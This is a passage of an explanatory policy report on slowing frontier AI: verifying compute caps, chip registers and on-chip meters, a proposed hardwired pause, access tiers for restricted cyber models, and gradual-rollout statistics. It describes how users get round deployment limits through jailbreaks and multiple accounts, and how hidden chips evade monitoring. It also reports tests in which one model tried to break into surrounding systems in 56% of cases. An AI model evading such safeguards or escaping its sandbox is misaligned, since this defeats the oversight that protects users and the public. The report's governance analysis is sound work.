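In the long run, they prefer a limit on risk, with independent assessors deciding whether a company stays below it. A company could then move faster if it found a safer method, which a fixed wait or compute share would not allow. They give the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which compounds to about 11% a year and is alarmingly high for a safety rule. Nobody can yet measure that risk well. They also accept that such a system would be more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious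 government than simpler rules would be.

### Regulators and rivals

Other critics fear the people who would enforce these limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his prediction that the biggest companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

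Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk is so immature, but would still rather have the government decide than let companies judge themselves. A fixed waiting period requires less discretion than deciding whether a particular model is safe, though letting an agency extend the wait brings back some of that discretion.

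The complaint about big companies is weaker for waiting periods than for rules that require a lot of paperwork. Under Amodei's proposal, a company well behind the frontier would not have to wait, so it could use its best model immediately while the leaders waited. But Tech Trenches is right that a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same testing and auditing costs as Anthropic, with much less money to pay them.

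Competition helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and wants a law to require the longer wait. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Gould and Bostock's figures are roughly right, a 60-day wait that only one company observed could eventually erase that company's whole lead. Google does not appear to be slowing down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

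An American law would solve that problem at home but would not bind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones, and suggests the true gap may be about two months wider because American companies often keep their best models private for a while. American companies would therefore probably stay ahead if a 60- to 90-day wait delayed them by two to five months. They would not stay ahead if a 15% compute cap delayed them by a year, unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

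ChinaTalk argues that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the United States' AI lead over China but probably not eliminate it. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, for example by training on American models' outputs, and without this help they would be an estimated 13 to 14 months behind. The leading American companies also have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. If both now use the same share of their compute for research, the American companies would still have more than three times as much research compute after a 4.4-fold cut. The conclusion is less certain if China gets many more chips, or if its companies find ways to automate research without American models to copy.

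## Checking that a compute limit is kept

Regulators still rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent way to confirm that a developer has declared every large training run. Under a reporting threshold, a false figure lets one model escape some testing. Under a cap, a developer that reports a false figure could exceed the limit undetected. Under a treaty, each government would be restricting its own companies while trusting a rival government to do the same. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and lists the size and speed of a developer's computing resources among the claims worth checking.

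### How ready the tools are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. Ansari collected proposals from the literature of 2022 to 2026 and merged those that overlapped. The four-step rating scale adapts "technology readiness levels", which engineers use to grade inventions from 1 (an idea) to 9 (a proven system). "Currently deployable" tools have a working prototype or product, "near-term" tools need engineering but no new science, tools that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" tools are only concepts.

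Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly documented version of a tool, or the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari did not test the tools, so one can get the top rating even if nobody has ever tried to fool it. The table lists the main tools, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What it measures | Who sees it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips rented, hours, power and network use | The cloud company | Currently deployable |
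| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting, who owns the customer, the stated purpose | The cloud company, and a regulator if the law requires reports | Near-term |
| Chip register | Each chip's identity, owner and history | The body that keeps the register | Near-term |
| Location check by signal delay | The chip's greatest possible distance from a known server | Whoever runs the servers | Near-term |
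| Physical inspection | Chips, equipment and records on site | Inspectors | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Patterns of power, network and chip activity | The cloud company or site operator | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion |
| Proof of training | Saved copies of the model and records of its data | Inspectors | Requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | FLOP performed | The body that issues licences | Requires R&D |
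| Built-in off-switch | Whether the chip has a valid licence | The body that issues licences | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval of a run by several parties | Digital signatures | The parties | Speculative |

### Whistleblowers, cloud customers and registers

Whistleblowers are the easiest addition to a company's own reports. A secret training run needs staff, and any of them could tell a regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include protections for whistleblowers. Such protections require an honest company to reveal little confidential information, but they give weak assurance, because a lack of reports may only mean that nobody dared to speak.

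Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. A provider can add up these chip-hours and raise a warning as a customer nears a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. At its full 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a customer would need at least 278,000 chip-hours to reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, and about 694,000 at a more typical 40% utilisation. A warning at 278,000 chip-hours would catch every such run on that provider's H100s, but it would also raise some false alarms. It would miss chips that the customer owns or rents from another provider.

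Identity checks like those banks use would help connect a customer's accounts. The provider would establish who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. President Biden's order, since revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers, but nobody has shown how reliable they would be against a customer who lied. A single provider can connect accounts in its own records fairly easily, but linking the records of many providers is harder and would intrude more on customers' privacy. A 2024 paper partly by OpenAI researchers, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, warned that reports on customers' usage could expose private matters and trade secrets.

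A chip register would also cover the computers that companies own. Each advanced chip would get an identity number at the factory, and the register would record every sale and move until the chip is destroyed. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations. New chips are fairly easy to register because only a handful of companies can make them.

Existing chips are much harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with tax records should do much better. They would need to, because even 1% of the 4.5 million untraced chips is 45,000, and if those were as fast as H100s, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 hours at 40% utilisation.

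A register would also show how much computing power each company and army has. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that some governments may refuse to list the chips in their military data centres, even if they want everyone else's listed.

The register records where a chip ought to be. To find out whether it is really there, a server at a known place can send the chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d has an upper limit:

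$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time between question and reply. A reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and replies to several servers narrow the area. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since a busy network can also cause the delay. Ansari's review cites an estimate that several dozen servers could locate chips this way for under $1 million over several years.

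Location checks don't show what a chip is computing, so its owner can easily accept them, but they are not much use on their own for enforcing a cap. They could start soon, though. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for ways to check a chip's location, user and use that could be working in about a year. They favour methods that private companies can run with existing technology, because the American agency that enforces chip export controls has limited resources.

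### Inspectors and workload checks

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare them with the register and confirm that chips which should be off have no power. Inspection gets the top rating because there is no technical obstacle to a visit. The rating is generous, since Ansari also cites an assessment that the most rigorous audits are not yet feasible. Those audits would involve visiting at short notice, monitoring continuously and destroying sample chips to see what is inside.

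Between inspections, a site's electricity use gives a rough idea of what it is doing, because a large training run draws high, steady power for weeks. Climate simulations and some other scientific work do too. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so a regulator could hardly punish anyone on that evidence.

Workload classification software looks for finer patterns in power, network traffic and chip activity, and can do so without reading the customer's code. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, in tests where nobody was trying to disguise the workloads. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be wrong, because most jobs in a large data centre would not be training runs. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, and the classifier were right 95% of the time on both training and other jobs, it would flag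 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Some of the training runs would also be lawful, and the classifier could not distinguish them from the unlawful ones.

An inspector then has to examine the flagged jobs. In a proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. The inspector picks one interval, repeats that part of the training and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. This can show that the declared run took place as described, but it can't rule out other runs. It also exposes the model and the data, so one proposal is to repeat the training on a neutral computer that both sides trust. A more elegant alternative is a sealed area on the chip that signs a statement about the work it has done. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but Ansari found that it could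 not yet do this for a job spread over several chips, as all frontier training runs are.

The AI Frontiers newsletter article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a much blunter approach called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies and could read, but not change, their messages, work logs, code and compute records. The inspectors could probably enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI doing AI research by itself.

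This needs hardly any new technology, but it requires each country to show its rival how its best models work. If the agreement then collapsed, the weaker side would have gained a great deal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei has proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access". This would give outsiders a similar view of a company without handing its secrets to a foreign government, but for that reason it would do little to reassure that government.

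### Limits built into the chip

A chip could also count its own operations and stop when it had used up its allowance. One design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the block disables its circuit until the owner gets a new licence, which is a signed code from the regulator. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. In another design, a separate processor sits with the AI chip in a sealed case, monitors everything that goes in or out, and wipes its secret keys if somebody opens the case. The cheapest option would adapt counters that the H100 already has, but Nvidia built those to help programmers find faults, and they would be the easiest to tamper with.

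A meter could report one total and keep the rest private, so it might protect trade secrets better than inspectors would. But it is politically harder to accept than inspectors, because whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's computers, which many governments would find unacceptable. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip is switched off would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Tom's Hardware adds that a criminal who got control of a kill switch could use it against legitimate users.

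A complete shutdown would also stop unrelated work on the same machines. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) therefore argues for chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary. It cites a finding that most proposals for hardware enforcement are still policy ideas, not designs an engineer could build.

By one estimate, on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. A treaty that relied on them could therefore start in about five and a half to eight years. If algorithms kept improving at 3× a year, a cap fixed today would by then allow 420 to 6,600 times as much effective compute as it does now.

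### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause", which would control which chips are made instead of metering their use. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. The United States and China would agree to stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which restrict operations that training needs and could be built to run only approved models. Until there were enough of these, governments would register the old chips and check that nobody was training on them, and then phase them out. The pause might last ten years.

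A chip of roughly this kind already exists. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1 from the start-up Taalas has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently built into its circuits. The company claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times the speed of an Nvidia H200, though nobody had published an independent test. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and at the same density a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips. The HC1 has room for small fine-tuning add-ons, so even a hardwired model isn't completely fixed.

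The case for the pause rests mainly on the supply chain. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a few governments could control the supply of new chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on LessWrong, also treats hardware as the only physical choke point.

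The scale of frontier training also makes violations harder to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. To pass the frontier in secret, a country would have to run an enormous number of chips for months while claiming to use them for something else.

The pause is meant to slow AI down, though the proposal suggests internationally run "scientific preserves" where researchers could still train models for declared purposes. It treats existing chips as a greater concern, because countries may not keep to the pause without a thorough census of them. Fithian expects most owners to be easy to find, since chips are expensive and businesses declare them to save tax. That should help locate companies' chips, but not those a government wants to hide. The plan would also depend from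 the first day on tools for checking that old chips aren't being used for training, and he concedes that these tools still need work.

Companies that own the approved models could become monopolies, because nobody could train a competitor. The paper would leave that to regulators. It also accepts that Washington or Beijing may lack the patience to keep cooperating, but argues that both would see that cheating now could lose them the agreement later.

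Holliday says the chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through training new models. That seems right, but they would not stop existing models from doing research. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone. Those improvements would make every old training chip that the census missed more valuable, so the pause would probably need limits on research as well.

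### Why checking gets harder

The authors say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A model that needed 100,000 chips at the start would then need two, running for the same number of months. If efficiency improved 1.5× a year, it would need about 1,700 chips, which a government could still hope to find. Progress would presumably slow if few people had chips to train on, but Barnett cites estimates of the past rate from 3× to 60× a year.

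Koopmanschap and Barten examine which kind of checking would fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They expect inspectors to keep control of the sites they already monitor, because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. They also expect governments to keep control of new chips, because the few factories that make them all could stop production. In both cases, they consider only what is technically possible, not the politics.

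Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of checking a compute limit. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under three days, so satellites alone could not enforce it even today. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who might reveal them. Two of the eight proposals, those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no measures for finding hidden chips.

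Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but Barnett expects the number of chips elsewhere to grow. Smugglers leave few records, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips. Training spread over many small sites could also weaken a cap that relies on monitoring large clusters.

Checking becomes harder still once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training it may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The model is also easy to copy, since the parameters of even the largest open-weight models fit in about a terabyte. A country could therefore delete its model and still be unable to prove that no copies remain.

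Even a pause that everyone obeys may become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the same share of it would do a given job 32 times as fast after five years. A violation that took 320 days at the start would take ten at the end, and inspectors would have to find it and persuade their governments to act within that time.

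### Proposed responses

For small sites, Barnett mainly suggests limiting the total memory of any cluster that inspectors do not monitor. If that failed, governments could reduce the permitted size of these clusters, though this would intrude on many more people. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but he thinks a competent adversary might avoid creating them. Intelligence agencies could also search for secret projects directly.

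Any restriction lasting more than a few months would probably also have to cover research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the field, so a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. Tracking researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research instead. The interviews would also seriously intrude on the lives of people who had broken no rule. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would restrict research, admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

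Governments could prepare to verify compute limits without first deciding whether to impose any. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical tools together. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis gives a good reason to start with new chips. If every new chip went straight into a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

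## Limits on who can use a system, and how much

The good or harm a finished model does depends on its deployment footprint, meaning how many people and programs use it, what they use it for, and what powers it has. A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit each of these separately.

| Part of the footprint | How the company limits it | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Checks on identity, employer and purpose | False identities, shared or stolen accounts |
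| Requests | A cap for each account per minute or day | Opening many accounts |
| Running copies | A cap on simultaneous sessions, or on the chips that serve the model | Using several providers |
| Inference compute per task | A cap on tokens, steps or time | Splitting the task into pieces |
| Tools and permissions | Software outside the model that blocks certain actions | Flaws in that software, or permissions that are too broad |
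| Places | Refusing accounts or connections from some countries | Routing traffic through a permitted country |
| Kinds of task | Training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, contracts | "Jailbreaks", which are prompts written to defeat the safeguards |

The company's servers handle every request, so many of these limits are simple to apply. The server looks up the account, adds up its recent use and rejects anything over the allowance. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers who use its cybersecurity models, describes request and token caps that depend on the customer's usage tier.

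A cap on requests does not fix the number of copies at work. If r requests arrive each second and each takes T seconds, the average number of sessions running at once is

$$K = r \times T$$

Ten million requests a day is about 116 a second. If each takes 30 seconds, about 3,500 sessions run at once. If each is an hour-long job for an agent, about 417,000 run at once.

Inference compute per task matters because a model that usually fails at something may succeed if it keeps trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

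$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a model has a 1% chance on each attempt of writing a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. Its chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts and about 63% in 100. Capping each account at 10 attempts would remove much of the danger, but a user with ten accounts would still get 100, so the cap depends on identity checks that stop people from opening several accounts.

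A company can also tighten one limit on a system while loosening another. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, it restricted access to the model but raised the maximum response length from 64,000 tokens to 1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The few people with access could therefore get almost 16 times as much text from one request.

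### Which limits companies can enforce now

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference on the same four-step scale he used in his review of chip controls. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already sells. These include all seven ways of enforcing a limit: access control, output filters, regional limits, rate limits, permissions for agents, sandboxes that isolate an agent's tools, and an off-switch. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and rated two of them one step lower.

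Ansari also judged each tool against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of skill with four roles: the developer, the company that serves the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Rate limits were relevant to six of these, and were adequate against two and partly adequate against the other four. Output filters were relevant to all twelve but adequate against only two, and inadequate against five. No tool was adequate against a highly capable state that itself serves the model.

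These limits therefore work best when an honest company applies them to ordinary customers. They do much less for a regulator who wants to cap how much inference the company itself runs, because the regulator would have to trust the company's own counters. The sealed area in some chips could also sign a statement about which model produced an answer, and Ansari thinks providers could offer this within two to three years. Zero-knowledge proofs would go further and prove mathematically, without revealing the model, that a particular model produced an answer, but he thinks they are five to ten years away. No provider he examined measures the energy used by each request. Location records show the region that accepted a request but may not identify the chips that ran it.

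Monitoring inference intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training does, because the records can contain what users typed. A company that does not store prompts protects its customers' confidential information but cannot search past requests for patterns of abuse.

### What open weights remove

All these controls work only if users reach the model through the company. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, monitor its use, slow it down, investigate abuse or update the safeguards. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but the developer may never find out about a violation.

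Tests done before release also stop being a good guide to how the model will behave, because users can fine-tune it, merge it with others or connect it to new tools, and nobody has to test the result. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safeguards from a closed model through the company's own fine-tuning service, but in that case the company can notice the attack and cut off the account.

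If a model is too large for its users' own computers, they have to rent chips, and the cloud company can still check their identity or limit their use. That control weakens as developers fit more ability into models that run on a laptop.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use or download weak models for learning, researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, whose weights would stay private. Public bodies, rather than developers, would assign each model the highest tier indicated by its abilities, its autonomy, the field it works in or its intended use. The proposal keeps many benefits of open weights, such as private use, independent research and less dependence on a few companies. Its weak point is that if someone finds a way to make a downloadable model much more capable after release, the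 regulator can move it to a higher tier but cannot get the copies back.

### Three restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not plan to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could have used it to do the same. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

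Access widened in stages. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. By August, business customers could use the successor, Mythos 5, inside a product that scans their code and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This lets many more organisations benefit from the model without open-ended use. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

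Access did not widen steadily. The US government used an export control order to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. With the government's approval, Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. A government can evidently cut off access to a hosted model quickly, including for defenders who rely on it.

By late November the newest version was Mythos 5.2, open to vetted security teams and life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Anthropic is building a system that would run these checks inside customers' own storage, for those who cannot let the company keep their data.

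OpenAI gave different users access to different abilities of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. A small group of testers got its advanced cybersecurity abilities first. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak security programme and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and developers within days.

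OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers above standard access. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, but Daybreak Red is for approved businesses and other organisations. Under the rules at the end of November, Blue users got fewer refusals from several older or smaller models, but for Astra they generally got the same safeguards as the public unless their organisation also had Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs a further approval. Approved customers may not resell access or build it into products for their own customers, and an administrator has to switch it on for particular staff or projects.

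The difference between tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access made little difference on this test, but it helps with other work, such as reviewing code and investigating attacks.

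Google released Gemini 4 Argon in a similar order. Trusted defenders and Google's own staff got it first, in a version without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to be next. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets the conditions for the trusted defenders. Google checks an organisation's security history and ethical record. The organisation may then give access only to its internal security teams, must track what they do, and may not share or sell the model.

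### What the restrictions achieved, and for whom

The best evidence of benefit is the number of flaws found. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. However, this figure doesn't show how many were fixed, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. Google says Argon found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed, but Help Net Security notes that Google did not say whether anyone had repaired it.

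Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks the restrictions prevented, but they did gain some time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, so the head start over other leading companies was probably short. The head start over attackers may be longer, since OpenAI and Google also restricted their models.

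The restriction is also not absolute. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Astra also has the same abilities for every customer, behind different safeguards. A member of the public who defeats the safeguards would therefore gain access to much of what the company reserves for vetted users. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Other filters also screen requests, so the real chance should be lower, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

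Safeguards can have little effect on a system's performance for ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Safeguards are more disruptive for people whose work resembles an attack. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate security work, and sometimes long tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software, the task stops.

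The more serious objection is unfairness. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, yet by June only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. The first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and later offered $35 million in credits. This should help volunteers, but they still need approval. The companies choosing the users also have a commercial interest, since Fortune describes defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI. When a company keeps the list secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the organisations that most needed help or its best customers.

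Giving the people who maintain widely used software access to a model a few months early seems worth the unfairness to everyone else. A repair to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs the update, including those who never had access to the model. This argument is much weaker for a small hospital that runs its own old software and wasn't given early access. It also weakens with time, because the advantage disappears once attackers have a comparable model, while defenders without access remain exposed.

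### Gradual rollout

A company can also release a system gradually until everyone has it. It first sends perhaps 1% of requests to the new version, watches for failures, and increases the share if none appear.

A short calculation gives the strength of a clean record. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

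$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n uses without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free uses, and ruling out one above 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

The table shows how long this would take for a service with ten million uses a day.

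| Share of use on the new version | To rule out 1 in 10,000 | To rule out 1 in a million | To rule out 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 hours | 30 days | 8 years |
| 10% | 43 minutes | 3 days | 300 days |
| 100% | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 30 days |

Starting small reduces the damage from common failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a seven-hour trial at 1% of full scale would cause about three failures, while a full release would cause about 300 in the same time. A single failure need not end the trial, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of uses. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 uses.

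The same rule helps in interpreting laboratory tests. OpenAI reports that in tests designed to tempt models to break into the surrounding computer systems, Astra never tried and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. If there were 100 such tests, seeing no attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

Gradual rollout is poor at catching the worst harms. Some are too rare to show up in a small trial. If a system is used 10 million times a day, a failure that happens once in 100 million uses would occur about every ten days, but a trial with 1% of that use would probably miss it for years. Other harms take time to appear. An AI system might write code with a hidden flaw that nobody notices for months, and each of those uses would count as a success during the trial.

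The formula does not hold for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not choose requests at random. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that had survived for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. By the rule of three, that record suggests a failure rate below 1 in 1.6 million for inputs like those in the tests, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Attackers may also avoid the trial by waiting until everyone has the new version.

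The first users may not resemble later ones. Security professionals who have passed a background check will rarely ask for help with a crime, so a lack of misuse among them is weak evidence about how the general public will behave. Releasing the system to a random 1% of users gives more representative evidence, but it exposes people to risk when they may not know they are in a trial.

### Permits for driverless cars

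Governments already limit how many automated vehicles may operate and where. American safety standards were written for cars with human drivers, and a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals can fail to meet some of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, can exempt a manufacturer that shows its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. Each exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts for up to two years, after which the manufacturer can apply to renew it. The delivery company Nuro received the first exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020. The cap was still 2,500 in early 2026, when a bill in the House of Representatives proposed raising it to 90,000.

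The cap applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and otherwise meets the standards doesn't need an exemption, so the federal government does not limit how many such robotaxis a company may run.

Capping the size of a fleet puts fewer people at risk, but it also delays the evidence that would justify lifting the cap. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance was 275 million miles, which again follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 2,500 vehicles, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 2.2 years to cover that distance, slightly longer than the exemption lasts.

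California approves self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A permit can restrict the cars to certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gained and lost these permissions within a few months. In August 2023 the commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while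 trying to pull over. The DMV suspended both driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

The staged permits limited the harm because the state could take the cars off the road at once. Cruise's cars had already driven millions of miles without a driver, but the permits had not revealed the problem because the accident resulted from an unusual combination of events. The regulator also depended on the company for an accurate account of what had happened.

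In 2025 the DMV drafted rules that would let it restrict a fleet's size, area or speed without suspending the whole permit. The rules would also require at least 50,000 test miles before a car company could move to the next stage. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 1 in 17,000 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles, so the minimum would identify only cars that crash far more often than people do.

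## Approval before a model is trained further or released

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to Mythos and Astra after building them. Leading developers also have rules for deciding, at set points, whether to train a model further, let their own staff use it, or release it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped or delayed training, and their decisions show how these approval gates work when waiting is expensive.

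### How a gate works

A gate starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. The threshold usually describes what somebody could do with the model. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Measuring that help directly would require a dangerous experiment, so the developer picks substitute tests, such as questions about laboratory work, and decides which scores count as a warning.

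The developer runs these tests on checkpoints saved during training. A model keeps improving between tests, and testers may get less out of it than a determined attacker would. The developer therefore has to act at a score below the dangerous one:

$$A = T - gw - e$$

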